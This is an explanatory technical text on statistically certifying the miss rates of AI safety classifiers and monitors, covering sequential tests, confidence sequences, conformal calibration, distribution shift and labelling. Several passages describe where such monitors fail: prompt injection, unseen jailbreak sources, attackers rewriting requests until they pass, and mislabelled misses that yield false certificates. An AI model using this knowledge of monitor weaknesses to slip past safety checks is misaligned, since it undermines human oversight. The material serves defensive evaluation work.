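*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checked software that issues a similar certificate for the reliability of AI agents. It simulated 8,000 sequences of 500 tasks each, in which an agent succeeded exactly 80 percent of the time, the highest rate that should not earn a certificate. Six versions of the test were fixed in advance, and the worst issued a false certificate in 4.71 percent of sequences, against the 5 percent allowed. The paper also warns that recalculating the verdict from the latest ratio is a programming mistake,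 because later results cannot undo a certificate once the ratio has reached the threshold. A cautious developer may still withdraw a certificate after a run of misses, since this cannot increase the number of false certificates.

When success rates are low, Pilditch's stopping tool for AI evaluations multiplies the width of its interval by five before deciding whether to stop, which gives a rare success more chance to appear. An e-process for a 0.1 percent target needs no such adjustment, because it cannot reach the stopping threshold of 20 in fewer than 2,995 cases.

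### The same test as a series of bets

The likelihood ratio can also be understood as the money held by a tester who starts with one pound and bets before each case that the classifier will catch it. The odds are fair if the classifier misses exactly 0.1 percent of cases. With *p1* at 0.01 percent, the tester stakes 90 percent of the current money each time. A catch increases the money by 0.09 percent, and a miss reduces it by 90 percent.

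If the classifier misses 0.1 percent or more, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and no betting system makes money on average. Turning one pound into twenty is therefore good evidence that the classifier misses less than 0.1 percent. This holds even if the tester changes the stake from case to case, provided each stake depends only on earlier results and is never so large that a loss would leave the tester in debt. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a paper on risk control for language models, proves this in much the same way as above, with no other conditions on the stake.

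Staking all the money each time corresponds to setting *p1* to zero. The tester then reaches twenty pounds after 2,995 catches without a miss, the same number as the fixed test that allows no misses, but a single miss loses everything. Staking 90 percent raises the number to 3,327, but a miss leaves a tenth of the money, so the tester can still reach twenty pounds after one miss, with 5,884 catches in total. The table compares these designs with the others.

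| Design for a 0.1% target | Cases with no misses | Cases with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no misses allowed, or staking everything | 2,995 | fails |
| Wald's test | 3,270 | 5,828 |
| E-process, staking 90% | 3,327 | 5,885 |
| Two planned looks | 3,688 | 4,992 |
| Fixed, one miss allowed | 4,742 | 4,742 |

Compared with the fixed test that allows one miss, the e-process with the hedged bet needs 1,415 fewer cases if the classifier misses nothing and 1,143 more if it misses once. A classifier whose failure rate is a tenth of the target catches all of the first 3,327 cases about 72 percent of the time, so the e-process usually needs fewer cases for such a classifier. The tester can also continue the e-process after a second miss, which would end the fixed test.

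### How the bet affects speed

The guarantee holds for any bet, but how quickly the test can stop depends on how well the bet suits the classifier. The growth rate measures this as the average change per case in the logarithm of the money. Choosing the stake that maximises the growth rate is called the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper on information theory. For these bets, setting *p1* equal to the classifier's true miss rate maximises it. Polson and colleagues show that the average number of cases a likelihood ratio needs to reach 1/α is about ln(1/α) divided by the growth rate.

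| Rate bet on (*p1*) | Clean cases needed | Extra clean cases per miss | Average cases, true rate 0.01% | Average cases, true rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,327 | 2,557 | 4,470 | often never certifies |
| 0.05% | 5,987 | 1,385 | 6,950 | 19,500 |

An e-process that bets on a miss rate of 0.01 percent shrinks in the long run for any classifier that misses more than about 0.039 percent. A classifier at half the target misses more than that, so it would reach the threshold only about half the time, even with unlimited cases. A bet on 0.05 percent eventually certifies such a classifier, after 19,500 cases on average. The fixed test with 82 percent power needs about the same number, 19,439. But the e-process has no upper limit on its length, and some runs will take far longer than the average.

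A tester who doesn't know the true rate can split the money between bets, since Polson and colleagues show that a weighted average of e-processes is itself an e-process. With half the money on each of the two rates in the table, a classifier with no failures passes after 3,884 cases. The half that grows has to multiply fortyfold instead of twentyfold, so a classifier at half the target rate takes at most about 24,000 cases on average, and one at a tenth of it takes at most about 5,500. If a developer is unsure which of these rates describes the classifier, the extra 557 clean cases seem worth running to avoid a test that may never finish.

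The tester can also learn the bet during the test, by setting *p1* before each case from an estimate based on earlier cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) compared learned bets with fixed ones in a search for weaknesses in AI systems, where the tester chose each case based on earlier results. The learned bets generally detected weaknesses more often. Their advantage is likely to be smaller for a good safety classifier, because a few thousand cases with at most one miss provide little evidence about whether its miss rate is 0.01 or 0.03 percent.

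### Confidence sequences

An e-process tests one target miss rate, while a confidence sequence gives a new interval or bound for the miss rate after every case. The probability that any of these intervals or bounds ever excludes the true rate is at most α. An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only for one sample size chosen in advance. Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967.

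The construction resembles the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes the general method. The tester runs a betting game against each candidate rate and discards the candidate when the money won against it reaches 1/α. The interval consists of the candidates that remain. By Ville's inequality, the tester discards the true rate with probability at most α.

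For an upper bound on the miss rate, suppose the tester bets in each game that the true rate is a tenth of the candidate rate. After *n* cases without a miss, the 95 percent upper bound is then about 3.33/n, compared with 3/n under the rule of three. After one miss it is about 5.9/n, compared with 4.7/n for a fixed test. The developer can read this looser bound at any time and need not choose the target in advance. A developer who set out to certify 0.1 percent but has seen no misses after about 33,300 cases can certify 0.01 percent.

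Confidence sequences are wider than fixed intervals because they have to be right at every sample size at once. A fixed interval can use all of its permitted error at one value of *n*, and its width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (Chang, 2026) gives a width of about √(log n / n), up to a constant, for a construction from Howard and colleagues (2021). The extra factor grows very slowly, but no method can remove it entirely. By the law of the iterated logarithm, if the intervals shrank as fast as 1/√n, the observed rate would eventually drift far enough from the true rate to make one of them wrong.

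Chang adds that the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas gives narrower intervals for outcomes between 0 and 1. Older formulas fix in advance how much variation to allow for, while the bets can adapt to the data. This difference matters a great deal for rare misses, and it is also why Hoeffding's inequality needs so many more cases than the exact bound.

### Experiments on evaluating language models

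Hsu and Shekhar tested whether confidence sequences can shorten the evaluation of a new language model. The evaluator has a fixed set of 500 questions and records of how earlier models answered them. A statistical model uses those records to predict which questions the new model will get right. After each answer, the evaluator updates the confidence sequence and stops if the interval for the new model's overall accuracy is narrower than a chosen width, between 5 and 15 percentage points. Otherwise, the evaluator chooses another question.

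They compared two ways of constructing the intervals. One is ordinary betting on an estimate of the accuracy. The other, called reverse information projection, uses the likelihood ratio between the predicted answers and the closest set of answers that has the candidate accuracy. They also compared rules for picking questions, from choosing at random to favouring those that should make the evidence grow fastest.

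The first experiment gave the methods the true probability that the model would answer each question correctly. The likelihood-ratio method usually finished sooner than betting. Picking the questions that seemed most informative made the betting method much slower than picking at random. A question that is rarely picked this way needs a large weight when it is, to keep the average unbiased. The evaluator then has to keep every stake small to rule out going into debt, so the winnings grow slowly.

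The second experiment replaced the true probabilities with predictions based on earlier models' results on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. It simulated five kinds of new model, some like the earlier ones and some very different. No rule for choosing questions was best for all five, but betting with randomly chosen questions was competitive in every case. Intervals shrank more slowly when the new model differed from the earlier ones, and poor predictions hurt the likelihood-ratio method more than betting.

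Hsu and Shekhar plot the savings as the average number of questions asked and don't give an overall percentage. They count a run whose interval never reached the required width as using all 500 questions. The experiments were small, with 50 runs for each setting in the first and 16 in the second. Most intervals contained the true accuracy at least 95 percent of the time, and Hsu and Shekhar attribute the few shortfalls to chance. They call their algorithm a heuristic because it checks only 200 or 400 candidate accuracies and is not in general a valid confidence sequence.

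These savings do not carry over directly to certificates for safety classifiers. Candidates spaced a quarter or half of a percentage point apart are too coarse for a target of 0.1 percent, and the widths of 5 to 15 points are coarser still. The experiments also measure accuracy on a fixed list of 500 questions, so the evaluator could find it exactly by asking them all. The finding about random sampling is more useful. Concentrating on prompts that the classifier seems likely to miss can make a test longer rather than shorter, because the results must be weighted to correct for that choice.

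Hait similarly concludes that, for a single claim about one population, drawing cases directly from that population and pooling them in one confidence sequence is a strong default. Keeping a separate running interval for each category requires many more cases to reach the same conclusion about the whole population, on the order of *J* times as many in an idealised comparison with *J* equally common categories. A developer should therefore keep separate intervals only when the category results are needed in their own right.

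### Faults that these methods do not repair

An anytime-valid method removes only the error that comes from choosing when to stop. Patra and Jha divide a study's design into assignment, sampling, monitoring, selection and analysis, and the choice of when to look and stop belongs to monitoring. In their example, a school district tests a reading app. If only schools that volunteered use the app, no statistical guarantee can rule out that those schools already differed from the rest. A test of a safety classifier on prompts that attackers would never send has the same weakness, and running it longer only tightens the bound for the wrong population.

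A developer who changes the classifier during the test must also reset the ratio to 1. Suppose the first version catches 3,000 cases in a row, which brings the ratio to about 15, and the developer then installs an update that misses 0.2 percent of harmful requests, twice the target. If the ratio carries over, the new version passes by catching just 327 more cases in a row, which it will do about 52 percent of the time. If the ratio is reset, the new version has to catch 3,327 in a row, which it would do about once in 800 attempts.

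Wrong labels can do more damage in a sequential test than in a fixed one. Suppose a classifier misses 0.15 percent of harmful cases, but the people checking the results overlook half of the misses, so the recorded rate is 0.075 percent. In the fixed 2,995-case test, this raises the chance of a false certificate from about 1 percent to 11 percent. An e-process with no limit on its length and a bet suited to the recorded rate is certain to issue a false certificate eventually, after about 87,000 cases on average. This happens because the recorded rate is below the target, and testing more cases cannot reveal that the records are wrong.

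## Conformal guarantees for a classifier's threshold

Every test described so far starts with a fixed threshold and ends in a pass or a fail. A developer who can move the threshold can instead start from a target miss rate and use labelled harmful cases to find a threshold that meets it. Conformal methods do this with a guarantee that holds however bad the classifier is, but with a bad classifier, the threshold must be so low that it also flags a lot of harmless text.

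The number of harmful cases needed depends on the kind of guarantee. For a 0.1 percent target, 999 cases are enough to keep the average miss rate within the target over many repetitions of the procedure. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence that the one threshold it actually uses meets the target needs 2,995 cases, the same number as for a fixed test with no misses.

### Calibrating on harmful cases

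Split conformal calibration is the simplest of these methods. The name comes from splitting the labelled data into one part for training the classifier and another for setting the threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a version for spam filters that limits how often ordinary email ends up as spam. For harmful requests, the procedure is:

1. Train the classifier and stop changing it.
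2. Draw *n* harmful cases from the target population, none of them used in training, and score each one.
3. Multiply *n* + 1 by the target rate *p0* and round down to get a rank, *r*.
4. Set the threshold at the *r*-th lowest score, so that the classifier flags any text scoring at least that much.

With 999 cases and a 0.1 percent target, *r* is 1. The threshold is then the lowest of the 999 scores, so the classifier catches all 999 cases.

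The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. When the next harmful case is ranked by score among the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, and the classifier misses it only if it ranks lowest. The probability of a miss is therefore one in a thousand, or less if some scores are tied. With fewer than 999 cases, *r* rounds down to zero, and the only threshold with a guarantee is one that flags everything. The minimum is 99 cases for a 1 percent target and 9,999 for a 0.01 percent target.

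All the calibration cases have to be harmful, because a guarantee for a mixture can hold even when one part of it has a higher error rate. Vovk's experiment split 4,601 emails at random eight times, each time using 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The method returned a set of possible labels for each email and made an error if the set left out the true one. When Vovk calibrated on spam and ordinary email together with a 5 percent target, the average error rate was 9.1 percent for spam and 3.6 percent for ordinary email. Calibrating on each kind separately brought both close to 5 percent.

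### The miss rate behind the average

The one-in-a-thousand probability is an average over two random draws, the calibration set and the next harmful case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this explicitly in its general theorem. Once a developer has drawn a calibration set and fixed the threshold, the classifier has a single true miss rate, which may be above the target.

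With the threshold at the lowest of 999 scores, the true miss rate exceeds the 0.1 percent target for about 37 percent of calibration sets. The miss rate exceeds a given value *p* only if none of the 999 cases came from the lowest-scoring share *p* of the harmful population. If the scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, this has probability (1 − *p*)⁹⁹⁹. The miss rate then follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999, which has an average of exactly 0.1 percent. Half of all sets give a rate below 0.07 percent, but one in twenty gives a rate above 0.3 percent.

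A larger calibration set brings the miss rate closer to the target without making it more likely to be below the target.

| Calibration cases | Threshold set at | Average miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 0.1% | Exceeded by one set in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | lowest score | 0.1% | 37% | 0.30% |
| 9,999 | 10th lowest | 0.1% | 46% | 0.16% |
| 99,999 | 100th lowest | 0.1% | 49% | 0.12% |

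The chance approaches 50 percent because the procedure aims at the target with no margin below it. A guarantee on the average is reasonable for a company that recalibrates often on fresh cases, since the average determines how many harmful requests get through in the long run. A regulator who has to approve one threshold needs a certificate, which limits the chance that the threshold is too high.

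### Why 2,995 cases come back

To keep the risk of setting the threshold too high within 5 percent, the developer needs 2,995 cases, as in the zero-miss formula. The sample sizes for the larger fixed tests also apply here. With 4,742 cases, the developer can set the threshold at the second-lowest score, which misses one calibration case. With 6,294 cases, it can be the third-lowest score, and with 16,959, the eleventh-lowest.

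The numbers match because choosing a threshold this way carries no selection penalty. At the borderline threshold, the true miss rate is exactly 0.1 percent. Raising a threshold can only add misses, so the developer's choice is too high only if it lies above the borderline. Because the developer sets the threshold at the lowest calibration score, that happens only if all the calibration cases score above the borderline. A fixed test at the borderline threshold gives a false certificate in exactly the same event. Since only this event can cause a violation, having thousands of possible thresholds to choose from does not increase the risk.

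This result is much older than machine learning. In 1941 Samuel Wilks worked out how large a sample must be for limits taken from it, such as its lowest and highest values, to contain a stated share of the population with a stated probability. These are called tolerance limits. Later in the 1940s Henry Scheffé and John Tukey extended the theory, which includes the beta distribution above. By the 1950s textbooks distinguished limits that contain the stated share on average from limits that contain it with high probability.

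Vovk showed that split conformal methods have both properties, and that the second follows from the classical results if one applies Wilks's limits to the scores. He calls the second property training-conditional validity, because it concerns the miss rate given the particular data the developer drew. He proves it twice, with Hoeffding's inequality and with the exact binomial distribution, and the binomial version again needs far fewer cases.

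A fixed test and a calibrated threshold therefore need the same number of cases, but a mediocre classifier may fail the fixed test, whereas calibration always produces a threshold. The developer finds out afterwards whether people will tolerate the false alarms at that threshold.

### Graded harm and conformal risk control

Some failures are a matter of degree. A monitor might catch three of the four harmful passages in a long conversation, and a developer may want to limit the share it misses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal calibration to any loss that has a maximum and never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. For losses between 0 and 1, the rule is to choose the least cautious threshold that satisfies

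(total loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ p0.

The added 1 counts the next case as having the largest possible loss. If the developer knew the next case too, they could choose a threshold that kept the average loss over all *n* + 1 cases within *p0*. Under exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1, so its expected loss would also be within *p0*. Using the largest possible loss instead gives a threshold at least as cautious, so the loss cannot be higher. When each case is either a hit or a miss, the rule becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *p0*, which is split conformal calibration with its minimum of 999 cases.

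The guarantee again holds only on average. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues had a program mark polyps in medical images and used 1,000 calibration images to limit the share of each polyp's pixels that it missed, with a target of 10 percent. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Because the average was so close to the target, a spread that wide implies that many individual splits exceeded 10 percent.

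Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give the high-probability version. They compute an upper confidence bound on the risk at each threshold, and choose the least cautious threshold for which the bound is below the target there and at every more cautious threshold. As before, the search needs no correction because the risk can only move one way as the threshold moves. They recommend the exact binomial bound whenever each case is a hit or a miss, which again gives 2,995 cases for a 0.1 percent target if there are no misses. Their Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, for graded losses, gives the same number, but allowing one miss requires about 5,700 cases, compared with 4,742 under the exact bound.

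### When the risk can go up as well as down

Conformal risk control gives no guarantee for error rates that can either rise or fall as the threshold rises. The share of a classifier's blocks that are unjustified is one example, because raising the threshold reduces the numbers of both justified and unjustified blocks. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target.

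One fix replaces each case's loss at a given setting with its worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with correcting only the average loss in the same way. Correcting the average is less wasteful, but its guarantee is proven only in the limit of infinite calibration data.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by treating the choice of setting as a series of hypothesis tests. The developer lists the candidate settings in advance and, for each one, tests the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds the target. A correction for multiple tests keeps the probability of certifying any inadequate setting at or below α. If no setting passes, the developer gets no certificate, as can also happen in *Available Guardrails*.

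The choice of correction greatly affects the number of cases needed. With 100 candidate thresholds, the Bonferroni correction tests each at the 0.05 percent significance level, so even a threshold with no misses needs 7,598 cases to be certified at a 0.1 percent miss rate. Testing in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious threshold, avoids the correction and reduces this to 2,995. For a miss rate with one threshold, fixed-order testing gives the same answer as the method of Bates and colleagues, apart from the spacing of the candidates.

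Learn Then Test is more useful when there are several thresholds to set. In the two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues describe, for instance, a harmful exchange gets through if either classifier fails to flag it. Many pairs of thresholds could have the same miss rate but different false alarm rates. The developer can use the data used for certification to pick the certified pair with the fewest false alarms, because the guarantee covers all the certified pairs together. An unbiased estimate of that pair's false alarm rate still requires fresh harmless cases.

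| Method | What it bounds | Harmful cases for a 0.1% target, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal calibration | Miss rate, on average over calibration sets | 999 |
| Conformal risk control | Any loss that never rises with caution, on average | 999 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | The same losses at the chosen threshold, with 95% confidence | 2,995 |
| Learn Then Test, fixed order | Any risk at every certified setting, with 95% confidence | 2,995 |
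| Learn Then Test, Bonferroni over 100 settings | As above | 7,598 |

The last three figures assume that each case is a hit or a miss.

### The cost in false alarms

A guarantee on the miss rate does not limit the false alarm rate. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a normal distribution, and those of harmful texts follow the same distribution shifted up by four standard deviations. This is a very good classifier, since a random harmful text outscores a random harmless one 99.8 percent of the time. A threshold with a miss rate of exactly 10 percent would flag 0.3 percent of harmless texts. Lowering the miss rate to 1 percent would raise that to 4.7 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent would raise it to 18 percent.

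The developer doesn't know where that last threshold lies and has to set a lower one to be confident. With a larger number of harmful cases, the developer can set a threshold closer to it, as the table shows for the same imaginary classifier at 95 percent confidence. The typical figures are medians over calibration sets.

| Harmful cases | Threshold set at | Typical true miss rate | Typical false alarm rate |
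|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | lowest score | 0.02% | 31% |
| 4,742 | 2nd lowest | 0.04% | 27% |
| 16,959 | 11th lowest | 0.06% | 22% |
| unlimited | the ideal threshold | 0.1% | 18% |

With conformal calibration, extra cases reduce the number of harmless requests the classifier blocks, whereas in a fixed test they raise a good classifier's chance of passing. Going from 2,995 to 16,959 cases would let through about nine more of every hundred harmless requests, which could easily be worth the expense for a busy service. But no amount of calibration data can get this classifier to block less than 18 percent of harmless requests at that target, so going lower would require a better classifier.

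The same trade-off appears when developers limit false alarms instead. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated language models that screen emails for phishing. For Claude Sonnet 4, calibration cut the false alarm rate from 4.0 to 0.8 percent but raised the miss rate from 6.2 to 12.5 percent. The models' scores took only 10 or 11 different values. A conformal guarantee still holds with such coarse scores, but the threshold can only move in large steps. If even one of 999 harmful calibration cases gets the lowest possible score, a developer with a target miss rate of 0.1 percent has to flag everything.

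### Monitoring language models

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of guarantee to a monitor that checks a model's output as it appears and raises an alarm at the first step that looks unsafe enough. The monitor misses an unsafe conversation only if it raises no alarm at any step, so the developer can give each conversation the score of its most suspicious step and calibrate on whole conversations. This calibration needs no correction for repeated checks, even in long conversations.

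In their experiments on harmful content, Schirmer and colleagues limited the false alarm rate, and the monitors stayed within the limits. How much harmful content the monitors detected depended on the classifier supplying the scores. With scores from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, they detected fewer than 80 percent of unsafe red-team conversations. They detected nearly all the unsafe cases in a dataset for which the scoring classifier had been specially trained. The team limited the miss rate only when the task was to detect wrong answers to mathematics problems. Both methods kept the miss rate within the target on that task, but the false alarm rate was high whenever the target was strict.

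Jawad and colleagues certified miss rates for attacks using Learn Then Test. They chose among written instructions for a general language model rather than among thresholds, because hosted models often return only a verdict, without a score. Their largest test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions inside text that an AI system will read, used 903 malicious and 897 harmless texts for certification, and another 294 malicious and 303 harmless texts for a final test. The confidence level was 90 percent, and the target miss rates were 10, 20 and 30 percent.

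They compared the Bonferroni procedure described earlier, which used a fixed set of twenty candidate instructions, with CRISP, which rewrote the instructions in rounds and used the certification results to decide what to try next. To keep the certification valid, CRISP used the protected cases only when the training data already suggested a pass, and the results it received revealed as little as possible about those cases. The table gives the results on the final test with GPT-4o mini as the classifier.

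| Target miss rate | Fixed set: miss rate | Fixed set: harmless texts allowed | CRISP: miss rate | CRISP: harmless texts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |

Every achieved rate is well below its target, partly because the procedures require a margin. With twenty candidates and 903 certification cases, a set of instructions qualified for the 10 percent target only if it missed at most about 7.4 percent of the cases. Two language models, two datasets and three targets gave twelve settings. The fixed set produced no certificate in four of them, while CRISP produced one in all twelve.

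Jawad and colleagues also repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of the same collection. CRISP issued 49 certificates at the 20 percent target and 50 at the 30 percent target. All 99 selected instructions met their targets on the test cases, with average miss rates of 9 and 15 percent respectively. This is good evidence that the method works as designed when test and deployment cases come from one pool, but the targets are at least a hundred times higher than 0.1 percent. Even with no misses, 903 cases and twenty candidates would not have been enough to certify a rate below about 0.6 percent.

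The denominator matters here as much as for ordinary test results. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control for AI agents that operate a phone, and bounds the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. If one proposed action in 200 is harmful, a monitor that blocks nothing meets a 1 percent limit.

### When deployment differs from calibration

Exchangeability fails if the harmful requests in deployment come from a different population from the calibration cases, because a new case is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If a new style of request always scores low, it will take the lowest place far more often than once in a thousand times.

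*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of safety checks on the actions of AI agents, set a 2 percent limit on violations for a detector that looked for overlap with an attacker's text. Removing the exact text lowered the detector's AUC from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. With the old threshold, violations then averaged 4.8 percent and reached 60 percent in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new cases reduced violations to 0.06 percent or less, though with such a poor detector, the new threshold probably blocked many harmless actions too. In tests with unfamiliar sets of tools, however, thresholds set separately for each field of an action stayed within the limit in all 24 conditions without recalibration.

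At any given threshold, the miss rates in the two populations can differ by at most the total variation distance between the populations, which is the largest difference in the probability of any one event. This limit is too loose to protect a 0.1 percent target well. If 1 percent of harmful requests in deployment are of a new kind that the classifier always misses, the average miss rate can rise to about 1.1 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound that also allows every calibration case to come from a different population, but it adds up a distance for each case. With 999 cases, a distance of 0.1 percent each is enough to make the bound useless.

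Weighted conformal methods correct for a known shift. Each calibration case gets a weight, *w*, equal to how many times more common that kind of case is in deployment than in calibration. For plain misses, the condition on the threshold becomes

(weights of missed cases + weight of the new case) / (weights of all cases + weight of the new case) ≤ p0.

Suppose encoded requests make up 10 percent of the calibration population but 50 percent of harmful requests in deployment. Each encoded request then has a weight of 5, and each plain one about 0.56. The weights of *n* calibration cases add up to about *n*, so with no misses, meeting the condition for a new encoded request takes about 4,995 cases instead of 999. With fewer cases, the method has to flag every encoded request. The guarantee still holds only on average.

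The correction has demanding requirements:

- **Overlap.** Every kind of harmful request in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the calibration set. No finite weight can represent a kind of attack that was absent from the calibration population.
- **Known weights.** The proof assumes that the developer knows the weights exactly. In practice a developer would estimate them, for example by training a second classifier to tell calibration cases from deployment cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues left the effect of estimated weights to later work.
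- **Stable labels.** If the weights depend only on the text, the same text must have the same chance of counting as harmful in both populations.

For a miss rate, the weights have to describe harmful deployment requests specifically, and a developer can only estimate them from a sample of such requests. Collecting that sample means labelling ordinary traffic, including requests the classifier let through, because the developer doesn't know which of those are harmful.

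A more cautious approach uses no weights. The developer calibrates a separate threshold for each known source of attacks and uses the lowest. The average miss rate is then within the target for each source and for any mixture of them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes multi-source conformal methods with a guarantee of this kind. For ten sources and a 0.1 percent target, the developer needs 9,990 cases in total to control the average miss rate, or 29,950 for 95 percent confidence that the chosen threshold meets the target. No Bonferroni correction is needed, because the chosen threshold can be too high only if calibration set too high a threshold for one particular source, the one that needs the lowest threshold to meet the target. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks from an eleventh source, or from someone who keeps rewriting a request until it gets through.

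## Which cases are sampled, how alike they are and who labels them

The 2,995 cases needed for a 0.1 percent target must be harmful, correctly labelled and drawn independently from the target population, whether a developer tests a fixed threshold or calibrates a new one. Real test sets often don't meet these conditions, and this can loosen the bound far more than the choice of statistical method does.

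### Harmful cases in live traffic

Drawing conversations at random from live traffic samples real use, but it requires a lot of labeling when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the sample needs about 30 million conversations to include 2,995 harmful ones. Someone has to label all 30 million, because nobody knows beforehand which are harmful. At a minute each, that takes 500,000 hours. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a paper on releasing data safely, describes the same problem on a smaller scale. When a group makes up 2 percent of records, finding 500 members means screening about 25,000 records.

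Labelling only the conversations that the classifier flagged is much cheaper, but it can't reveal misses, because every harmful conversation among them is one the classifier caught. It shows how many flags were false alarms and how many harmful conversations the classifier caught, and a classifier that missed half of all harmful requests could look excellent on both measures.

A tester has to label a random sample of the unflagged traffic to find misses. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) proves that such a sample gives an upper bound on what a selection program missed. Adding a second sample, drawn from the items the program selected, gives a lower bound on its recall. Both bounds hold only if the developer finalizes the program before seeing any labels.

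*SemReuse* (2026), which certifies the results of database searches written in ordinary language, shows that the miss rate is at most *p0* if the number of missed cases is at most the number caught times p0/(1 − p0). If a classifier flags 1,000 of a million logged conversations and reviewers confirm that 900 of those are harmful, it can have missed at most nine to meet a 1 percent target. To rule out ten or more misses among the 999,000 unflagged conversations, reviewers would have to label about 299,000 of them and find none harmful. A plain random sample of the whole log would need about 332,000 conversations to yield 299 harmful ones, so reviewing the flagged conversations first saves only about a tenth of the labeling.

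### Sampling suspicious traffic more heavily

Misses are probably more common among conversations that scored just below the threshold. Stratified sampling uses this by dividing the traffic into groups, called strata, and sampling each at its own known rate. Weighting each miss by one divided by its probability of being sampled keeps the estimate unbiased.

In the same log, a tester might label the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged conversations and one in 100 of the remaining 989,000, which takes about 19,900 labels. If the tester finds eight misses in the suspicious group and none in the rest, the estimated miss rate is 8 out of 908, or 0.9 percent.

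The upper bound is far worse. Each missed conversation in the lightly sampled group has a 99 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so if there were 298 of them, the chance of leaving them all out would be slightly more than 5 percent. Adding those 298 to the eight known misses gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 25 percent on the miss rate. Stratified sampling is good at finding misses and estimating their number, but when the tester finds none in a stratum, the bound depends on how thinly that stratum was sampled.

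For estimation, *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides cases into strata and samples likely errors more heavily within each one. Sampling only the classifier's errors would be ideal, but that would require knowing the labels in advance. The strata protect against misleading scores. A certificate needs more of that protection than an estimate does, because the misses that matter most may be those to which the classifier gives a very low score.

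### Synthetic cases and templates

Harmful traffic is scarce, so developers often write harmful test cases themselves or generate as many as they like with a language model. The bound on the failure rate then applies only to the population that the writer or model draws from, which may leave out whole kinds of real harmful requests.

Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with.

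Synthetic cases also tend to resemble one another. A developer might write 100 templates and fill each in 100 ways, for example by changing the chemical named in a question. If the classifier misses one version of a template, it will probably miss many of the others.

Survey statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the results for two variants of the same template. It is 0 if the variants behave like unrelated prompts, and 1 if the classifier either catches or misses all the variants of a template together. With *m* variants per template, the variance of the observed miss rate is larger than for independent cases by a factor called the design effect:

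design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If each template has *m* variants whose results have correlation *ρ*, the design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The 1 is each variant's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with the other *m* − 1 variants. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. For 100 templates with 100 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 50.5 and the effective sample size is about 198. A test with no misses then bounds the miss rate at about 1.5 percent, whereas treating all 10,000 prompts as independent would give a bound of 0.03 percent.

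### Evidence from language model benchmarks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this correction to language model evaluation by recommending clustered standard errors, which add the products of related questions' deviations from the mean to the usual variance. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so the benchmark gave about as much precision as a set of independent questions one ninth its size. The standard error nearly doubled for a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, but rose by only a tenth for another reading test.

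Templates can produce a much larger effect. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on maintaining industrial equipment, generates about 45 questions from each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.90. The design effect was about 40, so the roughly 5,000 questions were equivalent to about 130 independent ones. For a model with 75 percent accuracy, accounting for this correlation raised the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

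*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether an evaluator can predict, before running a test, how much precision is lost by using fewer templates. The experiment repeatedly drew 100 school mathematics problems from either 100 templates or 10. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals, which ignored the templates, contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. A pilot on 15 other questions predicted that the standard deviation would grow 3.49-fold, and the measured figure was 3.52. The textbook formula predicted only 2.77 because it did not account for the 100-template draws using up a large part of a small pool.

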